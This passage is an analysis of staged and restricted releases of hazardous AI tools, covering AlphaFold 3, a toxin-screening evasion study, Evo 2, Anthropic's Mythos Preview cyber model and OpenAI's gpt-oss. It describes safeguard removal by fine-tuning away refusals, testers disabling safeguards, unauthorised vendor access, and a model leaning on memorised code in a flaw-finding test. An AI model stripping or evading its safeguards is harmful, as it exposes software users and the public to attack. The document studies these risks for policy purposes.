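*Nature* held to its decision. Skipper said the journal's policy allowed exceptions to code sharing, in which case editors arrange alternatives such as pseudocode. In an editorial, the journal added that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* that *Nature* expected academics to provide their source code but had excused a company, which could lower standards across the field.

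The editorial's argument is a reasonable defence of publishing the paper, since without a journal's requirements DeepMind might have released a promotional announcement with no pseudocode. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Skipper's appeal to biosecurity. Other developers could rebuild the model from the pseudocode, so an editor who feared misuse would have had good reason not to publish that part.

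### How long each kind of access took

Several groups did rebuild it. The table counts the delay from the paper's publication on 8 May 2024.

| Access | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 on DeepMind's server, with limits | 8 May 2024 | none |
| Chai-1: another developer's weights, similar score on PoseBusters | 9 September 2024 | 124 days |
| AlphaFold 3 code, for non-commercial use | 11 November 2024 | 187 days |
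| AlphaFold 3 weights, for approved academics | from 11 November 2024 | 187 days, plus two or three for approval |
| Boltz-1: weights, training code and data, for any use | 19 November 2024 | 195 days |
| Protenix-v1: open model that its developer says beats AlphaFold 3 on equal terms | February 2026 | about 21 months |
| AlphaFold 3 weights without approval | not by November 2026 | over 30 months |

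Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, built Chai-1 in what it called "a few months of intense work". *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, one point above AlphaFold 3. The company first offered the weights for non-commercial use only, according to the preprint abstract on PREreview, but its current licence also permits commercial use. HelixFold3, an earlier reimplementation of AlphaFold 3, had appeared in August, also under a non-commercial licence.

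Boltz-1 gives the clearest evidence of how useful the pseudocode was. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), most of them at MIT, first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to DeepMind's paper and then changed parts of the design. They trained the model for 68,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, whereas DeepMind used nearly 150,000 steps on batches of 256, which took about four times as much computing. Wohlwend and colleagues report accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests. They can hardly have relied on DeepMind's code, which came out only eight days before their preprint.

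DeepMind's own release was less open than some headlines suggested. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users that they had to submit a form and wait two or three days for the weights. *Nature* recorded the release of the code in an addendum to the paper on 27 November. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) consulted the terms for the weights two years later, and they were still those of November 2024.

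The delay was four months for someone who needed a model about as good as AlphaFold 3 on one well-known test, but independent tests suggest a longer delay for harder problems. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compares how well the models predict the binding of antibodies and T-cell receptors, two kinds of immune protein, to their targets. When each model generated 100 structures per complex, AlphaFold 3 generally did better than both Boltz-1 and Chai-1. A review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, cites another benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of antibody problems, well ahead of the other models. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, is still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*.

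ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, may have closed the gap with AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the company's first Protenix model to January 2025. Protenix-v1 followed in February 2026, and ByteDance claims it is the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cut-off date, model size and amount of computing per prediction. If so, open developers took 21 months to match AlphaFold 3 fully, about five times as long as they took to match it on PoseBusters. Open-weight developers also caught up with o1 on popular tests first.

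AlQuraishi's group had a stricter goal, to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly. It started from the pseudocode in 2024. By November 2025 it had a preview version called OpenFold3 (Drug Discovery Online, *From The Editor*, 2025).

These figures don't show what DeepMind would have gained by also withholding the pseudocode. The closest comparison is the original RoseTTAFold, which was developed without a detailed description of AlphaFold 2 and took seven months to approach it. Chai-1, developed with AlphaFold 3's pseudocode available, took less time and came closer to matching AlphaFold 3, as one would expect if a detailed description helps. But the teams and models differed too much to estimate the effect from this comparison.

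### A toxin study with ten months of private repair

Researchers who want a particular protein usually order DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Before making the DNA, the company uses software to check the order for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous pathogens, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains.

In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and his colleagues found a weakness in this screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that freely available AI design tools could alter known toxins so that the screening software did not reliably recognise them. The researchers worked entirely in computer simulation, which left open whether the altered proteins would still be toxic.

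The team treated the discovery as security researchers treat a "zero-day", a software flaw with no fix yet. It told synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and kept the details from everyone else. Over ten months, it developed and distributed updates that greatly improved detection. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the researchers delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the updates. A preprint followed in December 2024, according to Microsoft's research site, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

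OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 lasted almost as long and produced no defence that worked well. The toxin team had an easier job because a small number of companies run the screening, and they wanted the repair and could install it as a software update. Secrecy was the weakest part of the plan, since the design tools were public and anyone with enough skill might have found the same flaw. After ten months the flaw was much less useful to an attacker, though nobody can tell whether the delay prevented an attack.

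### Access through a custodian

*Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised. He told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that replication by bad actors was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

The researchers then arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to hold the sensitive data and code. Other researchers can apply for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

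The restrictions end when the risk subsides. Microsoft's description gives no date and no test for when that has happened, so in practice the custodian, IBBIS, decides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, so IBBIS does not have to ask the company for money each year.

IBBIS has ties to the study, however. Tessa Alexanian, who works there, co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists her as a contributor along with staff of screening and synthesis companies. This gives the custodian expert knowledge of the material, but it also means that a critic who wants to challenge the study must apply to an organisation with a stake in it.

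Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Carter and Butchello (2026) discuss managed access for the tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. They thank Anthony Gitter, who wrote the AlphaFold 3 letter with nine others, for commenting on the paper. His involvement suggests that people can argue for reproducible science without opposing every restriction, though commenting on the paper doesn't mean he endorsed it.

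### Evo 2: leaving the danger out of the model

A developer can also publish the weights and try to keep a dangerous ability out of them. Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Its developers released it openly but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and humans from its training data, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. They wanted the model to perform poorly on those viruses and well on everything else. Despite this exclusion, researchers have since been able to use Evo 2 in designing viruses that attack *E. coli* bacteria and might one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

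Excluding data from training has not held up well against people determined to undo it. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* tested further training of Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been excluded, which partly restored the ability, according to the summary in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users had already done much the same with the first Evo model.

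The reason is that the withheld virus sequences are public, and the weights supply the expensive part, a general model of DNA. Someone who wants the missing ability has to pay only for the extra training. GovAI concludes that such exclusions slow or deter people but do not stop them. It adds that undoing an exclusion has historically taken time and skill, and argues that AI coding agents are changing the risks. None of these sources gives the delay in months.

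A model that recovers only part of an ability may still be of little practical use. Laboratory work is a further barrier. The scientists who built Evo 2 say that making large pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells remains slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. Excluding data does little harm to legitimate users, so it may be worth doing even if it adds only a short delay. It would protect far better if the excluded data were hard to obtain, or if the developer kept the weights on its own servers.

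### Reproducibility, and who should decide

The scientists' objection to AlphaFold 3 applies to any restriction on publication. Reviewers and readers cannot trust a result they cannot test, and other researchers cannot build on it. Yet a description complete enough for honest scientists to repeat the work also lets anyone else copy it. The release of Boltz-1 confirmed that DeepMind's method worked as described, and also made a similar model available to everyone online.

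A custodian can let some people replicate the work and not others. This works well for the toxin study, because few scientists need the material and those who do can probably show why. It works less well for a general tool such as AlphaFold 3, which thousands of laboratories want to use every day and adapt to their own problems. A committee could not examine each use, and every approved copy of the weights would add to the risk of a leak.

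Journals have less power over diffusion than these two disputes suggest. An editor can refuse a paper, and *Science*'s refusal pushed the toxin team to create a better system. But editors see the work only when it is finished, and they depend on authors to point out the danger, as Horvitz's team did. Authors can also publish without a journal, as Chai Discovery did when it launched its model with a post on its own website. Critics of *Nature* thought that DeepMind should have described AlphaFold 3 in a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to share everything. That would have protected the journal's standards, but it would not have slowed the copies, since other developers would have read the same pseudocode there.

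A lab can act much earlier than a journal and can restrict the weights themselves, but it decides for itself what to restrict and can reverse that decision. DeepMind dropped its server-only policy within days of the protest. In July 2026 it announced a wider programme to help governments and researchers deal with biological threats, and Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. DeepMind gives trusted partners access to some of its newest models for work such as designing vaccines. It classes these as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. DeepMind makes that classification itself, whereas an applicant for the toxin data has to satisfy a committee outside Microsoft.

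## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release to give defenders time

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code before other developers built similar models. Microsoft's toxin researchers had followed a similar plan, but they had one weakness to fix and a few companies to tell. Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that hundreds of separate teams would have to fix.

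About three and a half months later, an open-weight model completed a simulated break-in that only Mythos Preview had managed in early April. The hardest exploits took longer to spread. By November, open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Who got the model and what Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme for defenders. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's own service or a large cloud provider's, so they did not need its weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source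 software. Many partners had had access to the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

Anthropic told the public a good deal about what the model could do. It published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

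Carlini and colleagues kept the details of most flaws secret because over 99% of them were still unpatched. They published cryptographic hashes instead, as the Partnership on AI had suggested for unpublished papers. They promised to reveal the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

They also disclosed that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Another lab could therefore develop the same ability through ordinary progress, however well Anthropic guarded its methods.

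### How long the head start was supposed to last

Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if labs released such models carelessly.

In its April announcement, Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. It added that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, had estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*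 that open-weight models would catch up in "something like six months".

Anthropic did not set a date for ending the restriction. It planned to make similar models generally available once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests, and to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. A general release therefore depended on Anthropic's progress with safeguards, not on whether defenders had finished their repairs.

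At least one group got around the restriction by gaining unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. That is less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off someone who uses the model on its servers.

### Did Anthropic overstate the danger?

Some security experts suspected that Anthropic was advertising. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called Glasswing a fantastic public-relations move and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

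Britain's AISI tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated break-in, which it did in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

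A month later, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the break-in six times in ten runs. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did three times in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the break-in three times in ten runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Neither simulated network had active defenders.

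Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills that the debate had often confused. In one of them, developing exploits, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). People who thought the two models were equal had sometimes relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

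The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded in a public catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Epoch pointed out that Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, so cheaper or older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples.

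The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview produced five reports, only one of which described a real vulnerability, a minor one. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. That still saves defenders work, since people have to check each report.

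The split matters because attackers and defenders need different skills. Anthropic's main worry was exploits, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. Epoch's review supports that worry. But defenders used the model largely to find flaws, where its lead over models already on sale was less clear. Exclusive access may therefore have given them less of an advantage than the number of flaws they found suggests.

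### How the capability spread

Other closed models came close to Mythos Preview quickly, and open-weight models followed over the summer.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, with access for about 50 organisations |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model, makes a similar jump in AISI's tests |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
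| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted partners |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, with the weights due by 27 July |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, with the weights due two weeks later |
| 6 October | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 and other models to qualifying security professionals, in three tiers of access |

By August, four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's simulated break-in after the testers switched off the safeguards meant to block such use. The public could buy these models before Anthropic widened access to its own Mythos models, but the versions on sale kept their safeguards, so buyers could not freely use this ability.

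Anthropic's expansion also met an obstacle when the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the government later lifted the export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations.

#### Kimi K3: one completed attack, no complete exploits

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found mixed evidence of how far the model had caught up (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

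Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in in one of ten runs, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or 111 days counting to the date the weights were due. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI had said nearly the same about Mythos Preview in April.

However, one success in ten runs is a noisy milestone, because a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. Average progress is a less noisy measure. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6, which came out 161 days earlier. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

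The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the Chrome test that CAISI had also given Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. It contains 41 real flaws, and models earn partial credit for each stage of an attack they reach. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The final stage is a complete exploit, which lets the attacker run any code they choose. The most capable models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

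Scores that give partial credit therefore hide much of the difference. An attacker gains little from a model that completes half the stages of an exploit and then fails, unless a skilled person can finish the work. The agencies called the whole assessment preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

#### GLM-5.3: some complete attacks in realistic scenarios

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring an attack in several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress from closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so by that comparison the open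 model arrived about eight months later.

GLM-5.3 probably still trailed Mythos Preview on this test. Even if it had completed those three scenarios on every attempt, its overall success rate would have been 23%. Epoch AI lists rates of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5, though the models may not have been tested on exactly the same scenarios.

A separate Irregular test shows how hard it is to measure skill at finding flaws. The testers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. It could compare the altered program with the version it remembered, a method that would not help it find an unknown flaw. Irregular had seen closed models do this too.

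#### DeepSeek and OpenAI's restricted model

In November, Vals, another company that evaluates AI models, compared a DeepSeek model with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved partners can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises WIRED's report of the results. The models were tested on two simulated networks. In one, they had to break into a company through its public website. In the other, they had to break into one company to reach a second.

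OpenAI's model completed 81% of the objectives on average across the two scenarios, and DeepSeek's completed 73%. On the harder scenario, which was a longer attack, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model did slightly better on the easier one, at about 78% to 75%, and its lower overall score came entirely from the harder one.

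An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. The Geek points out that limits on access to closed models might therefore work less well than their developers had hoped. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thought the low price would also attract defenders.

#### Why there is no single delay

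The delays range from a little over three months to about eight months, and on one measure the open model had not caught up.

| Ability | Closed model | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing AISI's break-in at least once in ten runs | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 100 days |
| Average progress in the same break-in | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 161 days |
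| Finishing some of Irregular's scenarios | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | about 8 months |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Leading American models, 20 of 41 | Kimi K3, 0 of 41 | not matched in July 2026 |

The pattern fits AISI's July study, in which open-weight models trailed further on a long attack than on narrow tasks. A headline about an open model "matching Mythos" can mislead, because Kimi K3 matched one of Mythos's achievements and did so less reliably.

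Whether GLM-5.3 went further is disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it reached the level at which Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview dangerous. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it is six to seven months behind the closed models. That lag would put it level in August with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. But the index averages many tests and can miss a particular skill, and by October Epoch had evidence that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits under the right conditions.

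### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

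The companies reported these results themselves, and the results do not show how many flaws the same teams would have found with a model already on sale. A post that Mediafax reproduces describes a paper that tries to isolate the effect by comparing 13 large American firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excludes. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. But compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%.

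The lower figure is probably the better guide, because large firms outside China are more like the 13 and could buy other American models. It still suggests that Mythos Preview or the support that came with it helped. But Anthropic chose the firms, and those that expected to find more flaws may have been more eager to join. The number of flaws disclosed also doesn't show how quickly customers installed the fixes.

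#### The backlog in open-source software

Open-source software is harder to fix because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and began reporting what it found. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the first counts from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
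|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over that period, the list of possible flaws grew by about 28 for every flaw they patched. At the average pace of those five months, they would need nearly four more years to patch the flaws already reported. The later figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Many flaws on the list are also minor or may turn out to be false alarms.

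In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, it was probably missing some repairs that maintainers hadn't announced, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November the first reason no longer applied to the spring's reports. There was also a bottleneck before reporting, because people had to confirm most flaws first. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by then, and judged 94% of those to be real.

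Anthropic's customers patched their code much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Many defenders were therefore short of people to check and repair code, and access to a more powerful model could not remove that shortage.

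#### Doubts about the figures

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck audited Anthropic's records nearly five months after the launch and could not reconcile them. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

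Garrity also found that, among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that outside experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may know better than outside experts whether anyone can reach a flaw in practice, or they may have reason to play down its severity. Either way, Anthropic's counts of "high-severity" flaws are uncertain.

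Garrity still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. Like Schneier on Security, he objected that outsiders had to trust a company's incomplete account of its own programme. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but it also makes it hard to judge how much the restricted release achieved.

### Black October and the Firefox exploits

In October 2026, software companies disclosed many critical flaws within a short time. The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. People began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when AI's cyber risks seemed to become real, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain.

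Successful defence can produce a wave of disclosures, because defenders publish a flaw when they repair it. The release of GLM-5.3's weights only weeks earlier may therefore not be the cause. Lambert's best guess is that work on repairs had accelerated behind the scenes. Some of the disclosures may also have followed from Anthropic's timetable, since flaws it reported between 19 May and 18 June would have reached the 135-day limit in October.

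All of this is conjecture. Investigators would need to show that attackers had used an open-weight model to find or exploit these flaws before blaming such models, and trace the discoveries to Glasswing's members before crediting the project. An increase in successful attacks would be stronger evidence of harm than an increase in known flaws, though Lambert notes that even a large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange that month is weak evidence, because such thefts were already common.

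An Epoch AI experiment shows more directly what an open-weight model can do. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a security fix once Mozilla adds it to the public code, but users stay exposed until the next version reaches them. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to produce working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, Epoch used it to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited with Firefox.

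This proves that a model anyone can download has the capability, but not that criminals have used it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and would have only a short time before the update arrived. Epoch's researchers also chose a setting that favours the model, because a fix points towards the flaw and the model doesn't have to find one that nobody has noticed.

The result still means that defenders need to use a head start to get fixes installed as well as written. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so the flaw can become more dangerous until users install the fix. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it. A programme that produces thousands of fixes could therefore leave users who update slowly worse off for a time. Software makers could respond by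 shipping updates sooner, or by keeping security fixes out of the public code until the update is ready.

### Did the restriction delay open-weight models?

Nobody knows when Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The 100-day lag before Kimi K3 completed the break-in was slightly shorter than the average general lag of four months, so it doesn't suggest an unusual delay, but it might have been even shorter without the restricted release.

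The missing exploits are more suggestive. They are consistent with The Decoder's claim that Anthropic's filters had left Moonshot few answers about hacking to distil. Moonshot also could not openly buy Mythos Preview's answers. But exploit development may just be harder to learn, and public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic's restriction could have only a limited effect on its own, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had some of the same abilities, in the same month. Epoch AI later found in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also made a very large leap. The restriction also didn't hide that such a model was possible.

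Critics of the restriction disagree about its main fault. An article in Lawfare argues that withholding closed models matters less because open-weight models had already become extremely useful for several kinds of attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the limits excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. On this second view, the restriction harms the organisations left out of Glasswing. In June, when about 200 organisations had access or were getting it, Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools.

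That shortfall is the strongest reason to doubt that defenders used the head start well. A small hospital or water company gains from Glasswing only when its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. Until then, it is no better protected than before, while attackers' tools improve.

### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI adopted similar restrictions. It already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Just Security compares to Glasswing. Another programme, Daybreak, gives approved partners versions of OpenAI's models made for security work. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August 2026 and gave the higher one a more powerful model. That model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, wrote exploits better than the general version of GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Expanding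 Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

OpenAI divided access to its next flagship model differently. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September but reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, again only for selected customers in the higher Daybreak tier. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which had all worked with Mythos Preview, were among the first users.

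An AISI test shows how much ability these restrictions withhold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The result probably overstates what the models could do against a well-run company, because the network had no security staff to respond and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

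Leading closed models had therefore moved well beyond Mythos Preview by December. Defenders with early access keep an advantage as long as closed models stay ahead, even after open-weight developers match an older model. But the advantage was modest in Vals's test, where DeepSeek came within eight points of a restricted OpenAI model.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both announce powerful cyber capabilities, give them first to vetted defenders, and put filters on the versions they sell to everyone else. This is the beginning of a publication norm, though each company still chooses which defenders get early access and decides when to widen access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to run such large security projects.

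## Whether open-weight developers hold back their own releases

Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict their strongest cyber models, but other developers remain free to publish the weights of models that match them. Open-weight developers sometimes delay a release, usually by days or weeks. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, partly to test how dangerous someone could make it. Since then, Moonshot AI has waited 11 days between offering a model as a service and posting its weights, and Mistral, a French developer, has waited 23. Only Mistral linked the wait to outside testing.

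### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In a January 2025 reply that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. The company planned to release an open-weight model in June but postponed it twice.

OpenAI's first postponement of its open-weight model was unrelated to safety. Altman said that the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). In July, about a week before the new date, he said the team needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI's Aidan Clark explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5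 August, so the safety postponement lasted about three weeks.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the model as released, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained the model themselves at OpenAI, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker would be a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

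OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still answered general science questions as well as before. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and another for hacking, using 264 practice exercises.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the other three tests in the main comparison. It was better than human experts at answering written questions about biological threats but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

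The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals did not help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. No model in the comparison could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. This result is now outdated, because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed AISI's 32-step break-in within a year.

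Under OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss was below High in both biology and hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

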